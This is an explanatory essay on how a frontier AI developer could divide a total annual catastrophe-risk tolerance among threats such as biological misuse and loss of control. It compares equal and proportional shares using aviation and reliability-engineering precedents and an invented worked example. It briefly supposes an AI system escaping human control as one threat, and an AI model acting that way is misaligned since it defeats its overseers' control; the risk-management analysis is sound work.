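# Rules for dividing an acceptable level of AI catastrophe risk across threats

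## The total tolerance, the threats and a worked example

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and a developer that trains or releases one accepts some risk of catastrophe. A terrorist group might use the system to help build a biological weapon, criminals might use it to attack a power grid, or the system might escape human control and cause a catastrophe itself. A developer can set a ceiling on the total probability of catastrophe per year that it will accept from all these threats combined. It then has to decide how much of that permitted risk each threat may use up.

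A developer can allow every danger the same amount of risk, allow more to dangers that start out larger, or cut risk wherever the next reduction costs least. A related duty in British safety law, ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), requires an operator to keep reducing risk until further reduction costs grossly more than it is worth. Under any of these rules, a developer can reserve part of the ceiling for unidentified dangers. The rules produce different results from the same facts, so a developer short of safety staff or money has good reason to choose carefully.

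### Why a total needs dividing

Other industries commonly set limits on risk. American aviation rules limit the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung collect these figures in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) and call such limits risk thresholds. Each threshold specifies a kind of harm and the likelihood of it that a regulator or company will accept.

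A developer can write a safety case to show that it stays under its ceiling. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, for why the risk from a safety-critical system is acceptable. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adopts an older definition from the UK Ministry of Defence, which ties the argument to a given application in a given environment. The 2024 template starts from the broad claim that the system poses no unacceptable risk and breaks it into a claim for each domain, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. It then splits those claims further, until each is narrow enough for a test result to support.

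The split works only if the list includes every major domain and risks that are acceptable one by one do not add up to an unacceptable whole. Goemans and colleagues state both conditions but place them outside the scope of their template, and they expect developers to rely on third parties, including governments, to support them. A rule for dividing the total is one way to argue that the second condition holds.

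Suppose a developer has a ceiling of 100 units on its total risk and four safety teams, each of which knows only the ceiling. The biology team reduces the risk in its area to 90 units and reports that it is under the ceiling. The other three teams do the same. All four reports are accurate, but the developer's total risk is 360 units.

There is also an engineering reason to give each threat its own tolerance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team could apply a tolerance in its daily work by pairing a measurable sign of danger with a required strength of safeguard. In its fictional example, a model that reaches 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, must have a certain level of security, so that the chance of its causing $500 million in economic damage stays below 1% per year. Any two of the tolerance, the danger sign and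 the safeguard determine the third, so a cyber team that does not know its own tolerance cannot work out how strong its security has to be.

Safety engineers working on narrower AI systems have already proposed dividing a total risk limit. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes "risk budgeting" for the vision system of an automatic emergency brake. The regulator and the developer start with a total failure probability of one in a billion per operating hour. They split it across failure modes, such as noise from an ageing sensor, and weight each mode by how much of the operating time it affects. The weighted limits may not sum to more than the total, and engineers get a checklist they can test against. *CENTRY* (2026) adds up limits in the same way, but for datasets, hardware and models. That division is of little help here because a limit on the model covers biological and cyber misuse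 together.

### Terms and the constraint

The *total tolerance*, T, is the highest annual probability of catastrophe that the developer accepts from all threats combined. A *threat model*, or threat for short, is a described route from an AI system to a catastrophe. A threat's *share*, b, is the part of the total tolerance allotted to it. Its *baseline risk*, r, is its risk without the safeguards being decided on, and its *residual risk* is its risk with them in place. The *reserve*, R, is the part of the total tolerance not allotted to any identified threat. It is similar to the safety margin required by the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

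For n threats, the constraint on any division is

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ + R ≤ T.

Each team only has to keep its residual risk at or below its share. If every team does so, the residual risks plus the reserve cannot exceed the total tolerance.

Koessler and colleagues use "baseline risk" for danger that exists anyway and that AI makes worse, such as today's cyberattacks on infrastructure. The baseline here includes only risk that arises through the developer's own system. It is closer to the "inherent risk" of standard risk management, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) defines as the level before mitigations. The two levels can differ, because a developer that already filters dangerous requests counts the filter in its baseline when deciding on the next safeguard.

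A limit on one threat has to be stricter than a limit on all of them, because one threat makes up only part of the overall risk. Koessler and colleagues illustrate this with American rocket launches. Regulators used to set separate limits for explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure, each at 30 in a million. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the previous total of 90.

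### Three simplifying assumptions

The arithmetic rests on three assumptions, and each leaves something out.

The first is that every threat leads to an equally bad outcome. This means choosing one level of harm and asking how likely each threat is to reach it. Developers do not agree on the level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. If both companies accepted a probability of 1 in 1,000 per year, they would be accepting quite different levels of risk.

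All outcomes above the chosen level count the same, so a chemical attack that kills thousands counts as much as a permanent loss of human control. If one outcome is twice as bad as another, a developer could correct for this by counting its probability double. This correction fails for the most extreme outcomes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would seem to carry infinite severity in a conventional risk assessment. No positive share would then be small enough, so there would be no tolerance to divide among the threats.

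The second assumption is that each threat has an absolute annual probability. Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues would usually set the threshold on the absolute increase in risk, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. A threat's risk is therefore the probability that the developer's system adds, regardless of what rival systems add. This rules out a practice Ziosi and colleagues describe, in which developers variously compare their models with human performance, their own earlier models or competitors' models. If the baseline keeps changing, risk across the industry can climb while every company reports only a small increase.

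The annual window can miss harm that began with that year's model, because a biological weapon may take several years to develop, as Koessler and colleagues note.

The third assumption is that the risks can be added. For any set of events, the probability that at least one happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, and it is less if two can happen in the same year. Adding therefore gives a cautious ceiling, which is very close to the exact probability when the risks are low. Four independent threats at 1 in 4,000 per year sum to 1 in 1,000, and the exact combined probability is smaller by less than one part in 2,000. The gap widens as risks grow. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 per month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year and corresponds to a probability of about 11%.

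The ceiling is only as reliable as the figures that go into it. If thieves could steal the model through a cyberattack on the developer and use it to make a biological weapon, the biological estimate has to include that route, or the sum will be too low. The sum also leaves out any threat that isn't on the list.

### What AI sources say about dividing the total

Campos and colleagues write that developers may view a quantitative tolerance as a risk "budget" and "spend" it, up to the limit, on developing different capabilities. A company that wants a better coding model might allot more of its budget to the risk of cyberattacks that such a model could enable. Expert input should guide the allocation, taking into account each capability's expected benefits, the company's strategic priorities and the model's intended focus.

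These considerations are sensible, but they don't amount to a rule. Two developers with identical risk estimates could follow them faithfully and arrive at very different shares, and an outsider could not tell whether either had made a mistake. The list also favors what the developer hopes to gain and omits how much a given effort would reduce each risk.

Campos and colleagues say regulators should set the total tolerance through a democratically legitimate process, as happens in aviation. Until then, they want companies to set and document their own. In a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses as an input, third-party assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The cap would set the company's total but not how to divide it across threats.

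Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds lead to a consistent allocation of safety resources, because a company can measure cyber and biological threats in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and set the same limit for both. Most developers instead rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. These may correspond to different levels of risk for different abilities without anyone having intended it.

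The argument is sound but limited because, as Koessler and colleagues note, a company could get the same consistency without thresholds by estimating its risks and spending accordingly. It is also unclear whether limits at the same level are the right kind of consistency, since they can require very unequal effort. Because risk estimates for frontier AI are still unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would use thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them. The same caution applies to any share that a developer derives from such estimates.

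Developers have mostly not addressed the question. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management and found that companies tend to judge risks one at a time in their safety frameworks, and that criteria for accepting the total are often missing or implicit. They write that it is also unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable. Adding up the risks is hard partly because economic damage, mass death and the erosion of rights have no obvious common unit. But biological, cyber and control catastrophes are similar enough to add together roughly, and the lack of a perfect unit is a poor reason not to publish a total.

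Stelling and colleagues scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, on a scale from 0 to 100%. On defining a risk tolerance, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, while almost all the others scored below 10%. No company expressed its tolerance as a product of severity and probability. OpenAI, for instance, says how much harm counts as severe but not what probability of such harm would be acceptable. Google DeepMind expressly declines to attach acceptance criteria to its framework's thresholds for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

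These scores measure what companies have committed to in public documents, and a company may do more in private. SaferAI produced both the evaluation and the framework by Campos and colleagues that its criteria come from, so the evaluation is not an independent test of whether that framework is the right standard. The assessment of Anthropic covers its May 2025 policy, not the version released in February 2026. Even so, the finding that no company's framework paired a severity with an acceptable probability does not depend on fine judgments about scoring.

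Vague wording makes the problem worse. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that "meaningful uplift", a common phrase for the help a model might give someone building a biological weapon, lacks the quantitative definition needed for consistent enforcement. Amounts of uplift described this way can't be added together and compared with a ceiling.

### The worked example

One set of figures is enough to compare the rules. The figures are invented, not estimates of real risk, and were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and to make the rules give different results.

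One *point* of risk is a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year. *Effort units* measure staff, money, delay and lost usefulness together. The developer has a total tolerance of 100 points, or 1 in 1,000 per year, and faces four threats. The reserve starts at zero.

| Threat | Baseline risk (points) | As an annual probability | Cost per halving (effort units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 400 | 1 in 250 | 10 |
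| Cyber misuse | 200 | 1 in 500 | 20 |
| Loss of control | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 60 |
| Chemical misuse | 20 | 1 in 5,000 | 10 |
| Sum | 720 | about 1 in 139 | |

The baselines total 720 points, so the developer has to remove at least 620 of them, about 86%. Without mitigation, loss of control alone would use up the whole tolerance, and chemical misuse would use up a fifth of it.

The example's total of 1 in 1,000 is not a recommendation. It is at least a thousand times more lenient than the limits in a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, where the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges across industries and countries from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. Some expert opinion, however, suggests that the example's baseline risks are low. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed a panel of 272 experts, which put 18 of 24 AI risks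 above a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. Spread evenly over five years, 10% is roughly 2,100 points per year. These figures are not comparable with the example's, because the experts were judging AI as a whole rather than one developer's system, and they counted financial losses above $100 billion as catastrophic.

The *cost per halving* is the effort needed to halve the residual risk from a threat. Each halving costs the same as the one before, so bringing a threat from its baseline r down to a share b costs

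cost = (cost per halving) × log₂(r / b),

and nothing if b is equal to or above r. The logarithm simply counts the halvings. To bring biological misuse from 400 points to 50 takes three of them (400 to 200, 200 to 100, 100 to 50) and costs 30 effort units. Cyber misuse needs two halvings to reach 50 points, at a cost of 40 units. Loss of control needs only one, and that one costs 60. Chemical misuse is already below 50 and costs nothing. Fractions work as well: a share of 30 points for biological misuse means about 3.7 halvings and 37.4 units.

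These shares of 50 only illustrate the formula. They add up to 200 points, twice the total tolerance. The developer would have used 130 effort units and would still have 170 points of residual risk, rather than 200, because chemical misuse uses only 20 of its 50.

A constant cost per halving has a rough logic. If one filter stops half of all dangerous attempts, adding a second of equal quality that fails independently of the first leaves a quarter. In practice, an attacker who gets past one filter may well get past the next. Some measures can't be adopted in part, and some reduce several threats at once. Better security around a model's weights, the files that contain what it has learned, makes theft harder whatever the thief's purpose. The formula ignores all of this and would count the cost of such security twice. The high cost assumed for loss of control has some support, since Stelling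 and colleagues found that safeguards against it were the weakest part of companies' plans for treating risk, with a median score of 6%. That suggests the safeguards are immature, but the figure of 60 units remains a guess.

Each halving of biological misuse risk takes 10 effort units, but the first removes 200 points and the third only 50. The *marginal cost*, which is the effort needed to remove one more point from a threat at its present level, therefore rises as the risk falls. It is high from the start for loss of control, where the first 60 effort units remove only 50 points.

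## Equal shares for every threat

The simplest way to divide the total tolerance is to give every threat the same amount. With a total tolerance T, a reserve R and n threats, each share is

b = (T − R) / n.

In the worked example, 100 points divided among four threats gives each of them 25.

### The rule in reliability engineering

Engineers use the same rule to set reliability targets for the parts of a machine. Parts are "in series" when the whole machine fails if any one of them fails. If they fail independently of each other, the probability that the machine works is the product of the probabilities that its parts work. An engineer who wants the same target for each of n parts therefore takes the n-th root of the reliability required of the whole:

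part reliability = (system reliability)^(1/n).

*MIL-HDBK-338B*, an American military handbook on reliability, applies equal shares to a communication system made up of a transmitter, a receiver and a coder. The system needs a reliability of 0.729. The cube root of 0.729 is 0.90, so each of the three subsystems needs a reliability of 0.90.

Taking a root and dividing by n give almost the same answer when risks are small. The difference is visible in the handbook's example because the risks are larger. The system is allowed a 0.271 probability of failure, so dividing by three gives each subsystem about 0.09, while taking the root gives 0.10. In the worked example, where the total is 1 in 1,000 per year, taking the root would give each threat 25.009 points instead of 25. Division is slightly stricter, and it keeps the total risk within the limit even if the threats are not independent.

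The handbook describes six ways of allocating reliability and presents equal apportionment as reasonable when engineers know little about a system beyond the number of its parts. The method's "prime weakness", according to the handbook, is that engineers set each target without regard to how hard it is to reach. The communication example avoids this problem by assuming that all three subsystems are equally expensive to develop.

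If every threat in the worked example had the same cost per halving and started above its share, equal shares would be the cheapest division as well as the simplest. Suppose the developer moved 5 points from one threat to another, so that their shares became 20 and 30 instead of 25 and 25. The tighter share would require about 0.32 of a halving more, and the looser one would save only 0.26. But in the example, a halving costs six times as much for loss of control as for biological misuse.

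### Where aviation's one in a billion comes from

Aviation uses equal shares, applying the same limit of one in a billion per flight hour to each "catastrophic failure condition", meaning an effect of one or more failures that would kill several people and normally destroy the airplane. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, gives a short history of the figure in its guidance on airplane systems, *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

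The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that hazards in the aircraft's systems caused 10% of them. They therefore reasoned that the probability of a severe accident caused by systems should be less than 1 in 10 million per flight hour. This limit covered all catastrophic failure conditions together. The Concorde standard set no numerical limit for individual conditions, because under its fail-safe philosophy no single failure should foreseeably lead to a catastrophe, however improbable the failure.

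The regulators regarded the collective limit as onerous and somewhat impractical to apply, because engineers would have had to analyze every hazard and add up the results to show that an airplane met it. So they assumed that an airplane had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 1 in 10 million equally among them, which gave each condition 1 in a billion. The FAA first adopted the intent of this guidance in 1982.

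The FAA used the same reasoning for small airplanes, with different inputs. Its 2011 circular, *AC 23.1309-1E*, starts from the rate of fatal accidents in restricted visibility among single-engine airplanes under 6,000 pounds.

| Step | Large airplanes | Small single-engine airplanes |
|---|---|---|
| Historical accident rate per flight hour | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Part attributed to aircraft systems | about 10% | about 10% |
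| Target for all system failures together | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Assumed number of catastrophic conditions | 100 | 10 |
| Share for each condition | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |

The arithmetic is correct in both columns. The inputs are less certain.

Accounts of the historical rate differ. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, gives roughly four accidents per million hours worldwide in the 1970s, from all causes. A tenth of that is four per 10 million hours, and Vincent presents the target of one per 10 million as a deliberate improvement. In the FAA's account, the target only holds new airplanes to the existing record. Both rates could be right, since the accounts refer to different decades and may count different kinds of accident, but it is still unclear whether the target was meant to raise the standard or maintain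 it.

The 10% is a rough estimate, and the FAA includes no data to support it. The regulators used it to set the target for systems at a tenth of the overall accident rate, which gave systems the same share of the risk as systems already caused. They split the risk equally only in the last step, from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion.

The number 100 has the weakest support. The FAA justifies it only on the practical ground that adding up every hazard was too much work. The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), a European body of aviation regulators, acknowledge in their counterpart to the FAA's guidance, also titled *System Design and Analysis*, that they assume "arbitrarily" that there are about 100 such conditions. They explain that nobody could otherwise tell whether an airplane met the collective target until engineers had analyzed all its systems together. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis*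 (1988), an earlier version of the American guidance, includes the limit of one in a billion but not the derivation or the 100 conditions. It attributes its numerical criteria only to historical data on accidents and hazardous incidents. For small airplanes, the FAA bases its assumption of ten conditions on "past service history" and again gives no count.

The equal split guarantees the collective target only if an airplane has "no more than" 100 catastrophic conditions, as in the FAA's version. The JAA's version uses "about" 100, so the total could exceed the target. If an airplane had 300 conditions, each exactly at its limit, the total would be 3 in 10 million, three times the target. The FAA's present guidance also accepts a calculated probability of up to three in a billion as "on the order of" the one-in-a-billion limit. A hundred conditions at three in a billion each would also total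 three times the target. In practice many conditions are presumably well below their limits, but the equal split doesn't ensure this.

The 2024 revision keeps the one-in-a-billion figure but presents the original reasoning as history, not as today's justification. The FAA writes that the values have not changed since Concorde because service experience has shown that the safety they achieve, together with fail-safe design and qualitative guidance, remains acceptable. It adds that the values are not accident-rate goals. A manufacturer that meets the number must still show that no single failure would be catastrophic, and meeting the number is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

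So aviation offers only limited support for using equal shares in AI. The equal split was a convenience, and decades of flying showed that airplanes certified with it, alongside other strict rules, were acceptably safe. An AI developer could easily copy the split, but it has no comparable record to check the result against. It would also do well to copy the rule against single failures, for instance by requiring that the failure of one safeguard can't lead to a catastrophe.

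### Equal shares in the worked example

In the example, each team has to bring its threat down to 25 points. The reductions are easy to work out because three of the baselines are 25 points doubled a whole number of times.

| Threat | Baseline (points) | Share (points) | Halvings needed | Cost (effort units) | Residual risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 400 | 25 | 4 | 40 | 25 |
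| Cyber misuse | 200 | 25 | 3 | 60 | 25 |
| Loss of control | 100 | 25 | 2 | 120 | 25 |
| Chemical misuse | 20 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Sum | 720 | 100 | | 220 | 95 |

The developer needs 220 effort units to meet its total tolerance. More than half of that effort goes to loss of control, which accounts for only 14% of the baseline risk. The chemical team does nothing, because chemical risk takes up only 20 of its 25 points.

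### The case for equal shares

A developer can set equal shares once it has a total acceptable risk and a list of threats, without estimating baseline risks or what safeguards will cost. This is an advantage for frontier AI, where both kinds of estimate are poor, though it doesn't show how well the rule works when estimates are wrong. The developer still has to estimate each residual risk to check whether a team has stayed within its share.

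Equal shares are also easy to audit, because an outsider who knows the total and the list of threats can recalculate every share. Two developers with the same total and list get the same shares, which the considerations proposed by Campos and colleagues don't guarantee. A developer that departs from equal division has to explain why.

Equal shares also leave teams little to bargain over. The cyber team can't win a larger share by arguing that its threat is unusually large or its safeguards unusually expensive. Such arguments may well be true, but the people who know most about the cost of a safeguard are often those who would have to build it, and management may have no independent way to check their claims.

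The JAA's reason for dividing the aviation target also applies here. With its own share, the biology team can tell whether it has done enough before the other three teams finish their analyses. Any rule that fixes the shares in advance has this benefit, but equal division provides it earliest, before anyone has estimated a baseline or a cost.

### The case against equal shares

The rule's weakness, according to the military handbook, is that it ignores how much effort each reduction takes. In the example, bringing loss of control from 50 points to 25 takes 60 units of effort, while the same reduction in biological misuse takes 10. If the developer instead allowed loss of control 30 points and held biological misuse to 20, the control team would save about 15.8 units and the biology team would spend about 3.2 more. Equal shares rule out this split, even though total risk would be the same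 and the developer would have about 12.6 units left for other safety work.

Some of the allowance also goes unused. Chemical misuse leaves 5 points unused while the control team works hard to get down to 25. The developer could use those 5 points only by adding a rule for reassigning them. A cautious developer might welcome them as a safety margin, but the size of that margin depends on how far the smallest threat happens to be below its share. If the baseline risk from chemical misuse were 25 points instead of 20, the margin would disappear even though the developer would face more danger.

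The most serious objection in practice is that the shares depend on how many lines the list has. Suppose the developer splits biological misuse into two lines, one for viruses and one for bacteria, without any change in the danger. Each of the five lines now gets 20 points, so biological misuse may use 40 points instead of 25. The cyber and control teams together need about 26 more units of effort to each get from 25 points down to 20.

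Merging lines has the opposite effect. If a developer put chemical and biological weapons on one line, as Goemans and colleagues do, it would have three threats with about 33 points each, and the control team's cost would fall from 120 units to about 95. A list as long as the 24 risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* would leave each risk about 4 points. All of these lists may be sensible for their original purposes, but nobody drew them up to divide a risk tolerance.

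Aviation has the same difficulty. Vincent uses 100 conditions for a typical large aircraft, but also writes that at the level of the whole aircraft only a few conditions can lead to a catastrophe, such as an unrecoverable loss of control. Both can be true because engineers can count one broad condition or the many narrower ones that make it up.

The British regulators dealt with this by fixing the number of conditions in advance. An AI developer could similarly assume no more than, say, ten threats and allow each 10 points. Splitting biological misuse in two would then leave every other share unchanged, but biological misuse as a whole would get 20 points instead of 10, and the total would stay within the tolerance only if the list had ten threats or fewer. Bringing all four threats in the example down to 10 points would also take about 349 effort units instead of 220, and 60 points of the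 tolerance would go unused.

It would be easier to settle what counts as one threat before anyone calculates a share, preferably with someone outside the safety teams deciding. The developer could, for example, group all the routes that the same safeguards would block. Viruses and bacteria would then probably count as one threat. Whether chemical misuse belongs with them is harder to say, and in the example the answer changes the control team's cost by about 25 units.

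## Shares in proportion to baseline risk

A developer can avoid arguing over what counts as one threat by giving each threat a share in proportion to its baseline risk. A threat that makes up a quarter of the summed baselines gets a quarter of the tolerance. British aviation regulators reasoned this way when they set the target for all of Concorde's systems together.

With a total tolerance T, a reserve R and a baseline risk r for the threat in question, the share is

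b = (T − R) × r / (sum of all baselines).

Rearranging the formula gives the factor by which the threat has to shrink:

r / b = (sum of all baselines) / (T − R).

The risk from every threat has to fall by the same factor. In the worked example, that factor is 720 / 100 = 7.2, so every team has to cut its risk by about 86%.

Splitting a line on the list no longer changes the other threats' shares. Suppose the developer divides biological misuse into viruses, with a baseline of 250 points, and bacteria, with 150. They get 34.7 and 20.8 points, which together make the 55.6 points that biological misuse had as a single line. Under equal shares, splitting that line added about 26 effort units to the work of the cyber and control teams. A newly discovered threat would still reduce every existing share, as it should. If it had a baseline of 80 points, the sum would rise to 800 and every team would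 have to cut its risk eightfold.

### The ARINC method

Reliability engineers call this rule the ARINC method, after the ARINC Research Corporation, which developed it. Chang, Chang and Liaw (2009), in *Innovative reliability allocation using the maximal entropy ordered weighted averaging method*, trace it to a 1964 publication. An engineer starts with the present failure rate λᵢ of each subsystem, taken from past observation or an estimate, and with the highest failure rate λ* that the whole system may have. Each subsystem gets a weight, and the weight fixes its allocated rate:

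wᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

allocated rate = wᵢ × λ*.

The Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (MIL-HDBK-338B, 1998) applies the method to three subsystems that must together reach a reliability of 0.90 over 20 hours. That requirement allows about 0.0053 failures per hour, which the handbook rounds down to 0.005.

| Subsystem | Predicted failures per hour | Weight | Allocated failures per hour | Required reliability over 20 hours |
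|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.375 | 0.001875 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.000625 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.95 |
| Sum | 0.008 | 1 | 0.005 | |

Every failure rate has to fall by a factor of 1.6, so Subsystem 2, which was already the most reliable, gets the strictest target. According to the handbook, this is reasonable because a simple subsystem with a good record should get a stricter target than a complex one that has always been unreliable.

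The method assumes that the failure of any subsystem causes the whole system to fail, that failure rates stay constant, and that every subsystem operates for the whole mission. The first assumption fits AI well, since a catastrophe from any one threat counts as a failure of the whole. Constant rates are harder to accept, because a model's risk can change within a year as users find ways around its safeguards.

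The larger difficulty is the lack of data. *Assessment of Reliability Allocation Methods for Electronic Systems* (2025), a review of the field, notes that the ARINC method depends on failure records from similar subsystems already in use. AI developers have no record of catastrophes, so their weights would rest entirely on estimates.

The review goes further and calls the whole idea of allocating reliability faulty, especially for electronics built from off-the-shelf parts. It recommends that engineers instead estimate how reliable the available parts are and choose a set that meets the overall goal. An AI developer can choose its safeguards, though not its threats, so the advice to find out what is achievable before setting targets also applies to safeguards.

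### The proportional split of the worked example

The risk from every threat has to fall 7.2-fold, so every team needs the same number of halvings, log₂(7.2), or about 2.85. The entries below are rounded and may not add up exactly.

| Threat | Baseline (points) | Share (points) | Cost (effort units) | Change in cost from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 400 | 55.6 | 28.5 | −11.5 |
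| Cyber misuse | 200 | 27.8 | 57.0 | −3.0 |
| Loss of control | 100 | 13.9 | 170.9 | +50.9 |
| Chemical misuse | 20 | 2.8 | 28.5 | +28.5 |
| Sum | 720 | 100 | 284.8 | +64.8 |

The developer uses its whole tolerance, whereas equal shares left some points unused, but it still needs 64.8 more effort units. Loss of control accounts for 60% of the total.

The rule does badly in this example because it is strict wherever the baseline is low, regardless of how much effort a reduction takes. Halving the risk takes the same effort for biological and chemical misuse, so both teams use 28.5 units, but the biology team removes 344 points of risk and the chemical team removes 17. Loss of control has a low baseline and takes the most effort per halving. If the developer moved 5 points of allowance from biological misuse to loss of control, the control team would need about 26.6 fewer units and the biology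 team only 1.4 more.

Equal reduction factors can be unrealistic. *MIL-HDBK-338-1A*, an earlier version of the military handbook, warns that a tenfold cut in one unit's failure rate may be feasible while a twofold cut in another's is beyond the state of the art. It therefore treats any first allocation as tentative, for engineers to revise in light of feasibility, time and funds. An AI developer that adopted proportional shares would need to make similar revisions, and the shares would then no longer be proportional.

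The result also depends on how the example distributes costs across threats. If the costs per halving for biological misuse and loss of control were swapped, to 60 and 10 units respectively, proportional shares would still cost 284.8 units, because every threat needs the same number of halvings and the costs per halving still sum to 100. Equal shares would cost more, at 320 units, because the biology team would need four halvings at 60 units each. Proportional shares would be the cheapest possible division if the cost per halving were proportional to baseline risk.

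### Weights other than baseline risk

Two other methods from reliability engineering keep the idea of weighted shares but change what the weights measure.

The AGREE method takes its name from the Advisory Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment, an American defense body that published it in 1957. It gives each subsystem an allowed failure rate of

λᵢ = nᵢ × (−ln R*) / (N × wᵢ × tᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of modules in the subsystem, N is the number in the whole system, R* is the required system reliability (unrelated to the reserve R) and tᵢ is the subsystem's operating time. The number of modules stands for complexity. The factor wᵢ stands for importance. In ReliaSoft's *AGREE Allocation Model*, a guide for users of reliability software, it runs from 0, when a subsystem's failure does the system no harm, to 1, when it certainly causes the system to fail.

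Reliability Analytics' *Reliability Allocation* shows the effect of each weight on a system of four subsystems with 20 modules each, which needs a reliability of 0.9 over four hours. If all four have full importance, each must run for an average of 152 hours between failures. If one subsystem has 40 modules instead, its target falls to 95 hours and the others' targets rise to 190. If it has 20 modules but an importance of 0.1, its target falls to 13 hours, because only one in ten of its failures would make the whole system fail.

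For AI threats, the nearest equivalent of a module is a separate route to catastrophe. AGREE would then give every route the same allowance, so a team could enlarge its share by listing more routes. Equal shares have the same problem at the level of threats.

Importance is more clearly defined, as the probability that a serious incident turns into a catastrophe. A developer should not use it to set shares, because the shares already measure the probability of catastrophe and importance would be counted twice. Once the shares are set, the developer can use importance to turn a share into a limit on incidents. Suppose 1 in 100 incidents in which the model gives serious help to a would-be bioterrorist leads to a catastrophe. A share of 55.6 points, about one catastrophe in 1,800 years, would then allow one such incident about every 18 years. Monitoring staff are much more likely to notice when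 the developer exceeds the limit on incidents than when it exceeds the limit on catastrophes.

The conversion permits too many failures if the importance factor is set too low. Varuvel and Pruno (2018), in *Reliability allocation technique for complex system of systems*, object that AGREE misses the required reliability whenever an importance factor is below one. In the example from Reliability Analytics, the reliabilities of the four subsystems multiply to only 0.684. The system still reaches 0.9 if nine in ten failures of the less important subsystem are harmless, but falls short if fewer are. An AI developer would likewise permit too many incidents if it overestimated how often they end harmlessly.

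The feasibility-of-objectives technique, which dates from 1976, replaces failure rates with expert ratings. Engineers rate each subsystem from 1 to 10 on its intricacy, the immaturity of its technology, its operating time and the harshness of its environment. They multiply the four ratings, then divide the permitted failure rate among the subsystems in proportion to these products. In the Department of Defense's example, a system with six subsystems is allowed 878 failures per million hours. The guidance subsystem has ratings of 10, 10, 5 and 5, which give a product of 2,500 out of a total of 7,720, so it gets 284 failures. The structure subsystem has a product of 640 and gets 73.

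According to ReliaSoft's *Feasibility of Objectives Allocation Model*, the technique doesn't require a detailed failure history, which makes it tempting for AI. However, Chang and colleagues object that multiplying the ratings is misleading because they only rank subsystems and don't measure how far apart they are. The handbook's own figures illustrate the problem. Raising the structure's technology rating by one step, from 2 to 3, would increase its allowance by 44%, while lowering guidance's rating by one step, from 10 to 9, would reduce its allowance by only 7%.

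Chang and colleagues also complain that 36 different combinations of ratings give the same product of 1,280. This problem is less serious, since any method that reduces four ratings to one number will produce ties.

Immaturity of technology is the most useful rating for AI threats because it describes how hard a risk is to reduce, which the baseline doesn't measure. A developer would probably rate loss of control high, because companies' plans for treating that risk scored poorly in the evaluation by Stelling and colleagues. The higher rating would give the control team a larger share of the acceptable risk and soften the worst result of the proportional split. But a developer that neglected research on control could keep the high rating, and the larger share, for years.

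Operating time could stand for how long a dangerous capability is available, and environment for how many skilled attackers try to exploit it. Both would add little, because a competent estimate of annual risk already includes them. Intricacy might stand for the number of safeguards that have to work together, but experts would have trouble rating that consistently.

### Whether larger dangers should get more room

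It seems reasonable to give a larger danger a larger share, because a team that starts from 400 points has further to go than one that starts from 20. Equal shares required four halvings from the biology team and none from the chemical team, whereas proportional shares require the same number from both. But the total effort also depends on how hard each halving is, and a large baseline is weak evidence about that. A large risk may even be easy to reduce if nobody has yet tried the obvious safeguards.

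Equal percentage cuts require very unequal amounts of work, though they also look fair because every team gets the same percentage. An 86% cut takes the biology team 28.5 units of work and the control team six times as much.

The division should be fair to the public rather than to the safety teams, because the public bears the risk. If everyone is exposed to all four threats, and every catastrophe is equally bad, people have no reason to care how the 100 points are divided. If the threats fell on different groups, proportional shares would still leave the group in the greatest danger with 20 times the risk of the group in the least, as it was before the cuts. The group in the greatest danger seems to have little reason to consider that fair.

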